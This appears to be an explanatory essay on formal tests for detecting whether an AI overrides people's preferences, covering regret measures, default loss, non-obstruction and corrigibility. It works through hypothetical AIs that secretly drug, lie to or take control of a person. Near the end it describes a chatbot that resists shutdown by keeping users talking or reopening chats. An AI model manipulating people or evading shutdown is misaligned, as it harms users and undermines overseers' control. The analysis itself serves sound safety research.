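# Detecting whether an AI or another agent is overriding a person's preferences: the regret test and the reward-sensitivity test

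## What overriding a person's preferences means, and how to model it

An agent overrides a person's preferences when it puts that person in a situation where their behaviour no longer serves what they want. The agent can be another person, a company or an AI system, and its methods can range from a misleading advertisement to a drug or brain surgery. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed two formal tests for such cases. The regret test measures how far the person's choices fall short of the best plan for getting what they want. The reward-sensitivity test measures how much their choices would change if they wanted something else. Both grew out of research on value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that infer people's preferences from their behaviour and then act on those preferences.

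That inference can go wrong when advertising is manipulative. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, describe a machine-learning system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes that they buy the product, and naively concludes that they like it. A system that treats behaviour as evidence of preference has no obvious reason to discount the purchase, since an honest advertisement for something the buyer already wanted would produce the same data. The usual methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that people choose well, apart from perhaps some random mistakes, but a skilful manipulator causes mistakes in a consistent direction. Distinguishing the two purchases requires an account of what the buyer wants and a separate account of how her wants lead to purchases.

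### Policies, rewards and planners

A person's *policy*, π, is what they would do in every situation they could meet, including those in which someone has lied to them, drugged them or threatened them. The buyer's policy specifies what she does on the evening she sees no advertisement and what she does on the evening she sees one. Nobody could write down a real person's policy in full, but we assume the observer knows it perfectly, so that any remaining doubt about the person doesn't come from a lack of data.

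A *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Since most choices have uncertain results, comparing policies also requires their *expected value*, V, which is the average total reward a policy would bring, with each possible course of events weighted by its probability. For example, if a dinner is worth 1/2 to someone, and there is a one in four chance that the restaurant will be closed and they will go home with nothing, then setting out for it has an expected value of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

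The *planner*, p, is a map from reward functions to policies. Given a reward function, it returns how a particular person would behave if they wanted what that function rewards. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality, errors and biases. The *ideal planner* always returns the best policy for the reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann take a more human example from earlier work, the planner of someone who has long-term plans about where to eat but goes into a doughnut shop because it is nearby.

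A planner p and a reward function R form a *compatible pair* when together they produce the observed policy π, so that p(R) = π. Each compatible pair is a complete explanation of the person, in which the reward function describes what she wants and the planner describes how she goes about getting it. There are always many such pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

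### The heroin and the feast

Armstrong's October 2017 post *Rationality and overriding human preferences* gives a worked example in which an AI can either inject someone with heroin without their knowledge (I) or not (¬I). The person then chooses between more heroin (H) and an enormous feast (F). They choose the heroin if they were injected and the feast if they were not. The observer's only evidence is therefore that π(I) = H and π(¬I) = F.

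Armstrong considers three reward functions that might describe what this person wants. The first is pleasure, on which heroin scores 1 and the feast 1/3. The second is enjoyment, meaning pleasure that common judgement endorses as genuine, on which heroin scores 0 and the feast 1/2. The third is a *twisted reward*, a function that equals one reward if the agent intervenes and another if it does not. Here it equals pleasure after I and enjoyment after ¬I.

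He pairs these three rewards with two planners, which gives six combinations. The first planner is the ideal planner, and the second, the *forced planner*, returns heroin after an injection whatever the reward and is otherwise fully rational. (The post describes this planner as "fully rational conditional on I", which contradicts the rest of that sentence. The example only works if the planner is rational after ¬I.)

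| Planner | Reward | Choice after I | Choice after ¬I | Fits the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Pleasure | H | H | No |
| Ideal | Enjoyment | F | F | No |
| Ideal | Twisted | H | F | Yes |
| Forced | Pleasure | H | H | No |
| Forced | Enjoyment | H | F | Yes |
| Forced | Twisted | H | F | Yes |

Pleasure can't explain this person's behavior with either planner, because both planners are rational when there has been no injection, and a rational person who wanted pleasure would then choose heroin over the feast. This person does not. Enjoyment can't explain the behavior with the ideal planner, because a rational person who wanted enjoyment would, unlike this person, still choose the feast after the injection.

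The remaining combinations explain the person's behaviour differently. With the ideal planner and the twisted reward, she is rational throughout and wants heroin once she has had some. With the forced planner and the twisted reward, the injection compels her to take heroin, which by coincidence is also what her reward favours most. With the forced planner and the enjoyment reward, the injection compels her to take heroin while she still wants the feast, so this is the only pair in which her behaviour has stopped serving her reward.

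The choice between the two rewards determines whether an AI that means to serve this person will give her the injection. If it accepts the twisted reward, it will, because the heroin that follows is worth 1 and the feast without the injection is worth only 1/2. If it accepts the enjoyment reward, it will leave her alone, because the heroin is then worth 0 and the feast 1/2. In both cases the AI has the same facts about her behaviour and predicts it perfectly.

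The model also gives no reason to favour the sober person over the injected one. Armstrong points out that one could equally treat people as opioid-maximisers whose rationality is overridden by *not* getting an injection. The pair for this view combines the pleasure reward with a planner that is rational after I but always returns the feast after ¬I. This pair fits the behaviour as well as the other three.

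Armstrong had made the same point with a simpler example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017). A machine repeatedly presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. Pressing the switch the first time can be read as coercive brain surgery on a machine that loves the first button, as freeing a machine that loves the second button from annoying social obligations, or as changing which button gives the machine pleasure. A commenter objected that the framework does not apply to such a machine, and asked what values a retractable pen might have. Armstrong answered that many human values, the ones people have not examined much, behave rather like the machine. Even if that comparison is unfair to people, the example shows that the same behaviour can fit all three readings.

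### What changes when an override happens

In the model, the heroin injection changes the person's situation but leaves π, p and R the same. Her policy π already specified how she would act if injected, because the planner p and reward function R together produce the whole policy, including the part that applies after an injection. In ordinary speech, we would instead say that the heroin changed what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe overriding as a mismatch between R and her behaviour, not a change in p or R. R still ranks the feast above the heroin, but her behaviour after the injection no longer fits R.

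Holding R fixed gives the observer a standard that the agent cannot change. If the injection could rewrite R itself, an AI might satisfy anybody by first giving them wants that are easy to satisfy. But this protection is weaker than it looks, because the twisted reward is also a fixed function, one that rewards different things depending on whether the agent intervenes. Innocent changes in preference can be described the same way. If a friend drags someone to the opera and she then loves opera for the rest of her life, her reward function also depends on whether the friend intervened. The form of a reward function does not separate an acquired taste from a chemically induced one, so the observer's conclusion depends on which reward function they start with.

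One could object that the injection in the third story does not override any preferences, and merely makes the person less rational. *Rationality and overriding human preferences* replies that behaviour that serves R badly will serve some other reward better, so the AI is in effect forcing the person to pursue that other reward. This is true but trivial, because any behaviour maximises some reward function, such as one that gives 1 to each thing the person does and 0 to everything else. It seems better to take the reply as showing that "less rational" and "pursuing something else" are two descriptions of the same mismatch between behaviour and R. Armstrong's sensitivity test is meant to distinguish a person who is merely incompetent from one who is being controlled. An incompetent person would behave quite differently if they wanted something else, even if they never got it, whereas a person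 under the forced planner takes the heroin whatever they want.

An override is not necessarily *illegitimate*. A patient waking from an anaesthetic may try to pull out her own drip. Her surgeon has put her in a situation where her behaviour does not serve her reward, but she signed the consent form that morning, and the surgeon did nothing wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann present their model as a way to separate legitimate influence, such as informative advertising, from manipulation, but they concede in a footnote that it does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". Explaining why the surgeon's override was legitimate would probably require something like those two notions.

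In this literature, "regret" means the value a person could have had minus the value they got, rather than the feeling the word usually names. Someone who has just had heroin may feel wonderful and still have a regret of 1/2 by the enjoyment reward. A person can also lie awake over a decision and have zero regret in this sense, if the decision was the best one open to them. The regret test does not measure the feeling, though people's expressions of regret may give an observer some evidence about their reward.

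### Where the tests came from

Armstrong had already used heroin as an example in a 2016 post, *Heroin model*. The AI in that post can force heroin on someone or refrain, and it assumes people are rational. At first it is nearly convinced that people dislike heroin, so leaving the person alone has an expected value above 1.15, on a scale where the strongest preference counts as 2, and the AI refrains. Then it learns exactly how people react. They desperately seek heroin once someone has forced it on them, and mildly avoid it otherwise. If people are rational, only a twisted reward can explain that pattern. Under that reward, forcing the drug is worth 2 and refraining is worth 1, so the AI forces it. Learning more about human behaviour makes the AI behave worse, because its false belief is about the planner, and no observation of what people do could correct it.

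The discussion under that post raised a problem with the arithmetic. The person never chooses whether the AI intervenes, so her behaviour can't show how the two halves of a twisted reward compare. Subtracting 1,000 from every reward in the heroin half leaves her behaviour unchanged but reverses the AI's decision. Armstrong replied that reward functions need a common scale before anyone compares them, but the exchange ended without agreement on one. The same doubt applies to the 1 and the 1/2 in the 2017 example. It doesn't apply to comparing what the person gets in the heroin half with the best she could have got there, because the subtraction lowers both by the same amount.

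Between the two heroin examples, Armstrong tried a model in which a "rationality module", an early name for the planner, tracked how well a person was pursuing their reward, while a separate yes/no flag recorded whether an AI had overridden their preferences. He disliked the flag because it did not connect with the rest of the model and could not record degrees of overriding. *Rationality and overriding human preferences* recounts that he was about to split the model in two when he noticed that the shortfall in value already indicated whether preferences had been overridden, and to what degree. He stated both tests there, the sensitivity test only in a parenthesis.

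Appendix B of the paper with Mindermann uses a more general form of the regret test. The agent can either leave the person alone or intervene and choose any reward function, which the person will then pursue perfectly. The test yields the same three compatible pairs. The model again includes a yes/no variable, but here it only records the fact of whether the agent has intervened. The regret determines whether that intervention was an override.

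Armstrong warned that the model describes what it would mean to override a person's preferences but does not allow anyone to conclude that this is happening. An observer would have to know already that the person wants enjoyment and that the injection forces her choice, and they could not learn this from the feast and the heroin, however long they watched.

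## The regret test: how far choices fall short of the best plan

In the regret test, an observer subtracts the value of what actually happens from the value of the best plan, and treats the difference as a measure of how far an agent has overridden a person's preferences. Working out what the person wants is the harder problem, but for now we take the reward function R as given. The observer must still decide exactly what to compare, and Armstrong's work uses "regret" for two different comparisons.

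His 2017 post on the heroin and the feast gives this formula:

V∗(R|A) − Vπ(R|A)

Here A is the agent's action, V∗(R|A) is the value of the best policy the person could follow after that action, and Vπ(R|A) is the value of the policy she actually follows. A good name for this quantity is *situation regret*, because it compares the two policies in the same situation, the one the agent has put her in.

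The other formula comes from Appendix B of the paper with Mindermann:

max over b of Vπ(R|b) − Vπ(R|a)

The *action regret* is the value to the person of b, the best action the agent could have taken, minus the value of a, the action it took. Both values assume that the person behaves as she actually does, flaws included.

### Where the two regrets agree

Appendix B starts with a standard model of a person acting in the world, which consists of situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what follows. Armstrong and Mindermann make two copies of every situation by adding a variable that is either 0 or 1. The variable keeps its starting value and affects only the person's behaviour. She follows her usual policy when it is 0, and when it is 1 she follows πᵃ, the best possible policy for some other reward function Rᵃ.

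The agent acts only once, at the start. It can choose 0, which leaves the woman alone, or (1, Rᵃ), which puts her in the second copy, where she pursues a reward function Rᵃ that the agent chooses. A gambling company, for example, might pick an Rᵃ that rewards hours spent at its slot machines. Her job, family and bank balance are the same in both copies, but in the second she follows the best possible plan for maximizing her hours at the machines.

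The model also assumes that she follows the best policy for R when the agent leaves her alone. Choosing 0 therefore has the value V∗, which no other choice can beat, so the action regret of (1, Rᵃ) is V∗ minus the value of πᵃ. The situation regret is the same, because R and the way the world works are the same in both copies, and so the best she could do in the 1 copy also has the value V∗.

This agreement depends on the assumptions. For any action a, subtracting one formula from the other gives

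action regret − situation regret = max over b of Vπ(R|b) − V∗(R|a)

The right-hand side is the best result the agent could have achieved for this person, minus the best result still available to her after action a. In Appendix B both terms equal V∗. In other settings, the difference is positive when the agent has taken good options away from her and negative when she does badly whatever the agent does. For example, if she eats bread every night out of a habit the agent cannot break, her situation regret may be high each time while the agent's action regret stays at zero.

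The appendix defines an override (Definition 11). An agent's action overrides the person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret for R. This wording describes situation regret, because it concerns how badly her policy does from where she has ended up, although the formula just before it is for action regret. The difference doesn't matter inside the model. Setting the variable to 1 is not an override in itself, because the agent could choose R as its Rᵃ, and she would carry on as before with zero regret. However, the definition counts failing to make an imperfect person rational as an override.

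### The heroin example in numbers

The enjoyment reward is 1/2 for the feast and 0 for the heroin. After the injection, the feast is still available, so the best she could get is 1/2. She takes the heroin and gets 0, so her situation regret is 1/2. If the agent had not injected her, she would have eaten the feast, so the action regret of injecting her is also 1/2.

The twisted reward, which equals pleasure after an injection and enjoyment otherwise, gives different results.

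| Reward | Agent's action | Best she could get | What she gets | Situation regret | Action regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Inject | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Enjoyment | Refrain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Twisted | Inject | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twisted | Refrain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under the twisted reward, she does the best she can in either situation, so her situation regret is always zero. But injecting her would have given her a reward of 1, so the agent that refrains has an action regret of 1/2. In one write-up of the example, Armstrong gives a "maximum regret" of 1/2 for both rewards. The write-up's only formula is for situation regret, which is zero under the twisted reward, so he was presumably thinking of action regret.

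The last row is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "override". The agent does not alter the woman's bloodstream, and she has a feast that she wants, yet the agent scores as badly as if it had drugged her against her wishes. The 1/2 measures a missed opportunity, which Definition 11, read as a claim about situation regret, does not count as an override.

That 1/2 is also the least reliable number in the table, because it depends on how the two halves of the twisted reward compare, and her behaviour can't show that. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the difference between two reward functions, cites a theorem that explains why. The theorem lists every change to a reward function that leaves its ranking of policies the same. One can multiply all rewards by a positive number, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping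 the action's average fixed. One can also add a bonus for entering a situation and subtract it on leaving, which changes the total reward of every plan that begins in the same place by the same amount.

Such bonuses cannot affect situation regret, because it compares plans with the same starting point. They can affect action regret, because each of the agent's actions gives the person a different starting point, which can have its own bonus. An observer who knew exactly how R ranks all of the person's plans could therefore work out her situation regret, up to a choice of units, but not the action regret.

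### The locked larder

Suppose the woman wants the feast, worth 0.5 as before, but the AI has locked it in the larder and left her only bread, worth 0.1. She eats the bread. Since nothing better is available, her situation regret is 0. The action regret is 0.4, because she would have had the feast if the AI had left the larder unlocked.

The AI with the key is like a thief who empties someone's bank account, and the AI with the syringe is like a fraudster who persuades the account holder to sign the money away. Both leave the victim poorer, but only the fraudster gets the victim to act against their own interests. If an override means that a person's behaviour no longer serves their reward, situation regret is the better measure of it, and the locked larder is a different kind of harm. But an observer who looked only at situation regret would give the thief a perfect score, so it makes sense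 to report both measures.

An agent can also do both kinds of harm at once. If the AI injects her with heroin and locks up the feast, she can choose between bread and more heroin, and she takes the heroin. The action regret is 1/2, of which 0.4 comes from the lock and 0.1 from the injection. The situation regret is only 0.1. The drug controls her exactly as it did when the feast was available, but it now does her less harm, because she gives up bread instead of the feast.

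There is some reason to think that people distinguish between such cases too. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies how people judge which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. Researchers often assume that people compare the total reward in each stretch. The paper favours a model in which they compare regret, and the best possible behaviour in the circumstances has zero regret however poor the result. In one example, both stretches collect a total reward of −2, but only one was the best available course, and the paper suggests that readers would probably prefer that one.

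In the same way, a woman who eats bread because the larder is locked has a regret of 0, but if she eats it because an advertisement has put her off feasts, her regret is 0.4. This supports using regret to measure how well somebody is acting. It gives weaker support for using regret to judge whoever caused the situation, because the model describes how people compare two stretches of behaviour, not how they assign blame.

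### How much regret is high regret?

Definition 11 requires "high" regret but gives no threshold. Armstrong wanted a measure that comes in degrees, and an observer can still say that one action causes more regret than another. But a rule that forbids AI systems to override people's preferences needs a threshold, and it can't be zero, because everybody falls short of the best possible plan every day.

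A threshold for regret is also hard to set because the units of reward are arbitrary. If we multiply the enjoyment reward by ten, the injection's regret rises from 1/2 to 5, although the woman wants the same things in the same order and behaves as she did before. Armstrong and Mindermann confine rewards to the range from −1 to 1, but this only caps regret. Dividing every reward by ten still keeps it within the range and cuts the regret to a tenth.

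*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) demonstrates the effect with algorithms that choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Regret in that field is the payoff an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. Some pairs of tests were identical except that payoffs ran from 0 to 1 in one and from 0 to 50 in the other. Three of the algorithms aren't affected by the scale of the payoffs, so they made the same decisions in both tests, and their average regret was exactly 50 times as high in the second. A fourth is affected by scale, and in one pair of tests its average regret was 31.8 with the smaller payoffs and 833 with the larger ones, about 26 times as high.

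People may be more like the fourth algorithm, since many of us choose more carefully when more is at stake. An observer who multiplies R by ten must then also change the planner, so that it treats the larger rewards as the old planner treated the smaller ones. The new pair fits the behaviour as well as the old one, and the regret is still ten times as high.

One remedy is to divide regret by the difference between the best and the worst value the person could get. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result proportional regret:

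(V∗ − Vπ) / (V∗ − Vmin)

Its value is 0 when the person does as well as possible and 1 when she does as badly as possible. The injected woman scores 1, because heroin is the worse of her two options, and her score stays the same if we multiply R by ten or add a constant to it. An older measure, relative regret, divides by V∗ alone, so adding a constant does change it. Adding 1 to every reward would lower the injection's relative regret from 1 to 1/3.

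Proportional regret is undefined when the best and worst values are equal, as they are when the locked larder leaves only bread, because the formula divides zero by zero. Turner sets the result to 0, reasoning that nobody can incur regret under such conditions, and *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) does the same for a similar normalisation. Skalse and colleagues avoid the division by multiplying the other side of their inequality by the range instead. Both approaches are reasonable, and the situation regret in the larder example remains 0.

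A more serious problem is that the score now depends on options unrelated to what the agent did. Suppose a shopper prefers one brand of salt by 0.001, and a misleading label gets her to buy the other. If those are her only options, she has ended up with the worst one, so her proportional regret is 1, the same as for the heroin. An unrelated option can also lower the score. Suppose we put a bottle of poison worth −9.5 in the kitchen. The woman would never touch it, drugged or sober, but the range grows from 1/2 to 10 and the score for the injection falls from 1 to 0.05.

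The length of time matters in a similar way. Over 10,000 evenings, or about 27 years, the difference between a feast every night and heroin every night is 5,000. One evening's injection then has a proportional regret of 0.0001, if it doesn't affect the other evenings.

It seems better to express one loss as a multiple of another loss to the same person. By the enjoyment reward, she loses one feast from the injection and four-fifths of a feast from the locked larder. These ratios stay the same if we multiply R by ten or put poison in the kitchen. The observer still has to decide how many feasts make a regret high, but can judge that from her life rather than from the units of R. The method doesn't help compare regret between people, because a feast may mean far more to one person than to another.

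### How much should the ideal planner know?

Situation regret compares the person with an ideal planner, so it depends on what that planner knows. Armstrong and Mindermann use the best of all possible policies as the ideal. They explain in a footnote that the person in their model cannot learn, so a fully rational planner must already know how the world responds to every action. Action regret needs no ideal planner because it only compares the results of the person's real behaviour.

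Chess illustrates the problem with comparing a person's choices to an all-knowing ideal. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the opponent is the agent. A player who knew in advance how her opponent would answer every move could nearly always find a winning line, since even strong opponents make mistakes somewhere. A player who loses has therefore missed such a line and has a situation regret of about 1. By Definition 11, the opponent has overridden her preferences simply by playing chess against her. Similarly, someone who buys a house with a hidden crack in the foundations has high regret even if nobody knew about the crack.

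Limiting the ideal planner to the information that the person has would remove the house buyer's regret, because the purchase was the best choice on the evidence, but it would also remove the regret of someone who acted on a lie. Suppose the feast is in the unlocked larder, there is bread on the table, and someone else will eat the bread if the woman goes to look in the larder. At first she is 90% sure that the feast is there. The AI then tells her that the larder is empty, and her confidence falls to 10%. Going to look now has an expected value of 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, less than the 0.1 she gets from the bread, so she stays at the table.

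Her situation regret is 0.4 compared with an all-knowing ideal, but zero compared with an ideal that has only her information, because staying was right given what she now believes. If a less convincing lie had left her 30% sure of the feast, going to look would have been worth 0.15, and staying at the table would have given her a regret of 0.05 on the second measure. This measure therefore gives the lowest regret for the most convincing lies. The action regret is 0.4 for both lies, since she would have had the feast if the AI had kept quiet.

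One could instead give the ideal planner the information the woman had before the AI spoke. She was then 90% sure of the feast, so going to look was worth 0.45, which is 0.35 more than staying at the table. This version of the test detects the lie, but it doesn't detect an agent that sees her heading for the wrong cupboard and says nothing. To decide whether the test should detect that silence, the observer needs a view about what the agent owed her.

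Limiting the ideal planner's information lowers the chess player's regret much less. She can't know her opponent's replies in advance, but she can see the whole board, and a perfect calculator with the same view would still beat most human opponents. She can't calculate far enough ahead to match it. Her regret would fall to zero only if the ideal planner shared her limits on thinking as well as on information.

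Armstrong and Mindermann mention research that models people as choosing the best of the limited computations they can perform. They note that this approach could in theory reclassify many biases as optimal, though in 2017 they knew of no practical algorithm for it. If an advertisement works by exploiting a hasty habit of thought, and that habit is the best the buyer's brain can manage in the time, an ideal planner with the same limits would make the same purchase, so her regret would be zero.

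None of these ideals gives the right answer every time. The all-knowing one at least makes errors that are easy to notice, such as counting every defeat at chess as mind control. The limited ideals make errors that are harder to notice, because they give a score of zero to a victim who doesn't know that anything has happened to her.

### Lost rationality or a different goal?

Situation regret also doesn't distinguish an agent that has taken control of somebody's choices from one that has only made her worse at choosing. A sedative that puts the woman to sleep before dinner makes her miss the feast, as the heroin does, and each has a regret of 1/2 under the enjoyment reward. Armstrong replies that the agent is in effect making her pursue some other reward, but this is true of any behaviour.

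Appendix B seems to support the reply better, because there the agent does choose the other reward, Rᵃ, as part of its action. But Rᵃ can be any reward function. Giving the sedative can therefore be modeled as choosing a reward function that gives 1 for lying still, which the sleeping woman then pursues perfectly, so her case has the same form in the model as that of the woman at the slot machines.

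The reply becomes more informative if the observer has to name the other reward in advance, and an obvious candidate is the agent's own objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Regret covers at most the harm. In the paper, an AI system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the system's reward in training. The paper also notes that some definitions of manipulation between humans require the manipulator to benefit. A dealer who gives someone her first dose for free benefits by gaining a customer, while a waiter who puts a guest to sleep by mixing up two glasses doesn't benefit.

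The agent's gain isn't enough to identify an override either, since a restaurant also profits when a woman who wants a feast orders one. She has no regret, unlike the dealer's customer. Checking for both a loss to the person and a gain to the agent would separate the dealer from the waiter and the restaurant. But this check would miss an AI that overrides people because of a malfunction and gains nothing from it. It also requires the observer to know what the agent is trying to achieve, which Armstrong's test does not.

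## Choosing the baseline: when failing to help counts as overriding

Under Definition 11, an agent that fails to make an imperfect person rational is overriding that person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this awkward consequence, which they trace to regret having "no natural zero or default".

Suppose a woman has the ingredients for a dinner worth 0.5, misreads the recipe, and ends up with one worth 0.3. An AI foresaw the mistake and could have prevented it by speaking up, but stayed silent. Her situation regret is 0.2, because an ideal planner would have read the recipe correctly. The action regret is also 0.2, because speaking up would have got her the better dinner. Both regrets would also be 0.2 if she had read the recipe correctly and the AI had tricked her into the mistake.

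### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong stood by this result because the AI he had in mind exists to serve a person's reward. If it knew that reward and did nothing while she failed to get it, it would not be doing its job. He also thought the difficulty was an old one. Someone who tells an AI to reduce suffering expects it to cure diseases, then realises that the instruction also covers forcing everyone to avoid the slightest unpleasant emotion. He likewise saw no clear line between telling an AI not to force people to act against their rewards and telling it to make sure they get as much reward as possible. He concluded that we had better get the reward right.

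The defence shows that silence can be a failure, but failing someone isn't the same as overriding their preferences. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has failed at her job about as badly as anyone can, but she hasn't held him under, and an inquest would distinguish between the two.

The definition also allows some alarming kinds of help. An agent could take over the cook's behaviour, as the one in Appendix B can, and make her pursue her own reward perfectly. This would raise her dinner from 0.3 to 0.5 and leave her with no regret. By Definition 11 the takeover isn't an override, but leaving her to cook badly can be one. Other researchers had argued that a robot that best serves human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational human, and Armstrong and Mindermann write that the "darker side" of this argument is that such a robot would take control away from the human altogether.

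Some people don't want the help. *Preferences over non rewards*, a post in a series on learning human values, describes a believer in a mistaken religion who wants to go on believing. He avoids certain sceptical arguments, though he is sure his deity would protect him from doubt if he looked into them. If his reward counts only the money and time he loses to his faith, an AI that withholds the arguments leaves him with high regret. If his reward also counts his wish to keep believing, the AI may be right to say nothing. According to the post, preferences about one's own preferences and knowledge fit poorly into the model of planners and rewards, so we shouldn't expect regret to settle whether the AI neglected him or respected his wishes by staying silent.

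### Measuring from what would have happened anyway

The obvious remedy is to measure from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The *default loss* of an action a is

Vπ(R|∅) − Vπ(R|a)

where ∅ stands for the agent's doing nothing. The result is positive when the action leaves the person worse off than inaction would have, and negative when it leaves her better off. The table sets it beside the two regrets, for the two harmful actions from the regret test and two cases in which an AI merely fails to help.

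| What the AI does | Situation regret | Action regret | Default loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injects her with heroin (enjoyment reward) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Locks the feast in the larder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stays silent while she gets 0.3 of a possible 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Withholds a gift worth 2 from a person already choosing well | 0 | 2 | 0 |

By action regret, not giving someone a present can be four times as bad as drugging her. Default loss avoids this absurdity. It also shows what action regret is made of, since action regret always equals the default loss plus the most that the agent could have improved on doing nothing:

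action regret = default loss + [max over b of Vπ(R|b) − Vπ(R|∅)]

In Appendix B, the bracketed term is zero because the person already does as well as possible when the agent leaves her alone. The lack of a default causes a problem only when she makes mistakes of her own or the agent can give her something she wouldn't otherwise have.

The bracket is also the same whatever the agent does, so default loss and action regret rank the agent's actions in the same order. An AI that tried to minimize its default loss would still take over the cook. Default loss only makes a difference when a rule uses it as a limit, allowing the agent to do anything that doesn't leave the person worse off than if it had done nothing.

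Such a rule lets an agent offset its manipulation by helping in other ways. Suppose somebody else has locked the larder, and the woman is about to eat bread worth 0.1. The AI unlocks the door, then lies to her about the feast so that she takes a soup worth 0.3. Its default loss is −0.2 because she is better off than she would have been without the AI, but the lie still made her miss the feast. Her situation regret of 0.2 measures the effect of the lie, which is a good reason to keep both measures.

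Default loss also has the same weakness as action regret under the twisted reward. The heroin injection then has a default loss of −1/2, as if it were a present, but we can't confirm that value from her behaviour.

### Non-obstruction

Default loss still requires the observer to know what the person wants. In 2020 Turner, whose later work is the source of proportional regret, proposed a test that requires less knowledge. He wanted to explain why people want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that the systems let people correct them and don't manipulate people. His explanation was that a corrigible AI doesn't get in people's way, whatever they turn out to want.

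An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals S if, for every goal R in the set, the person does at least as well with the AI on as with it off:

Vπ(R|on) ≥ Vπ(R|off), where π = pol(R)

The function pol takes a goal and returns the policy the person would follow if she had that goal, so it is a planner. If "off" is the default, the condition means the default loss is zero or less for every goal in S, where the person's behaviour is recomputed for each goal. Turner would allow a very small shortfall and suggests measuring over a reasonable period, such as a year.

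He illustrates this with a small game. When the AI is off, a person chooses between doughnuts and dogs. When it is on, the AI chooses for her and can also pick pancakes. Suppose there are three possible goals, each giving a value of 1 to one of these options and 0 to the other two. An AI that always picks pancakes raises the result for the pancake goal from 0 to 1, but lowers it for the doughnut and dog goals from 1 to 0. Always picking doughnuts obstructs the dog goal, and always picking dogs obstructs the doughnut goal, so no fixed choice passes for all three goals. An AI that added pancakes to the options and let the person choose would pass, because her choice depends on what she wants.

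The observer doesn't need to know which goal is the person's, but does have to decide which goals belong in the set S. Some clearly don't, such as torture, which most people would want an AI to obstruct, and the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, which every AI obstructs by being switched on.

### Objections and replies

Critics said that the proposal leaves much of the problem to the choice of pol, and the heroin example supports them. Let S contain enjoyment and pleasure, and suppose that the AI, when on, injects the woman. If pol is the forced planner, the result for enjoyment drops from 1/2 to 0, and the AI is obstructive. If pol is the ideal planner, a woman who wanted enjoyment would eat the feast despite the injection, so the AI passes. Both planners are consistent with her actual behaviour, provided we pair the ideal one with the twisted reward.

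A pol that overstates a person's competence can let a harmful AI pass the test. Suppose turning the AI on commits someone to a scheme that pays slightly more than her old life if she makes forty correct decisions in a row, and ruins her if she gets one wrong. Under a pol in which she never errs, the AI passes, and her ruin counts as her own fault.

Turner replied that pol is supposed to include people's real limitations, and he didn't claim that anyone could work out what pol is. He sees non-obstruction as a way to understand what is good about corrigibility, not as a method for building safe AI, just as Kepler's laws are not a method for getting to the moon. That seems a fair answer for a concept, but it is less help to an observer trying to detect overriding, who needs a particular pol to put into the formula.

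Non-obstruction can also forbid an AI from sharing useful information. Suppose a person can't yet tell whether she wants P or Q, and the plan she would follow on her own is excellent for Q but only 40% as good as it could be for P. The AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for Q and far better for P. Anyone in doubt would want to hear about this plan, but telling her would lower the result for Q by 1%, so a strictly non-obstructive AI can't mention it.

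The same critic thought this could go badly wrong on a larger scale. People left to themselves might accidentally create a world that is perfect for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles and regrettable for everyone else. The AI would then have to serve those enthusiasts at least as well as that world would have. To do so, it might have to lock in the hairstyles early, because people would later prefer something else.

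Turner doubted that people's unaided prospects are so lopsided, and expected them to manage reasonably well at a wide range of goals. He also suggested allowing a small margin, and the critic agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. If the person needs only 98% of what she could have had with the AI off, the AI can tell her about the better plan, but it would still have to stay silent if that plan were only 90% as good for Q. Losses within the margin can also compound. If an AI used the full 2% in each of a hundred updates, and the observer compared each version only with the previous one, the person would end up with about 13% of what she began with.

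Another suggested repair was to compare the AI with what the person could do if it were off but she knew everything it knows. This removes the AI's reason to hide information, but it also brings back the original difficulty, because a silent AI fails the test whenever anything it knows would have helped. Its author came to doubt the repair for a different reason, which is that the baseline assumes people are far better informed than they really are.

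The off-state may also be terrible. If people never switch on this AI, they may switch on another that destroys the world whatever anyone wants. Against that baseline, an AI that kills everyone doesn't count as obstructing anyone. Turner raised this problem himself, along with a slower version. Suppose people deploy a series of systems to maximise ad clicks, and each leaves them slightly less able to get what they want. A weak but well-meaning AI deployed afterwards passes the test while barely helping, because the world is already in poor shape.

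He replied that the comparison should be with an earlier state of affairs, such as the early 21st century, rather than literally with switching this one AI off. This would reveal the gradual decline, but the latest system would also get credit for every medicine discovered since then and blame for every war.

### What Carey and Everitt proved

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies non-obstruction in a simpler setting with a single decision about shutdown. An AI acts, a person either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the AI responds. The running example is a future chatbot that is rewarded in training for keeping people talking. It might shape the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new chat window when she does.

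Their main result uses two conditions. An AI is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down when the person asks. A person is *vigilant* if she asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she can expect to do worse by letting the AI continue. She may ask more often than necessary. The AI ensures vigilance if its behaviour leaves her vigilant with probability one.

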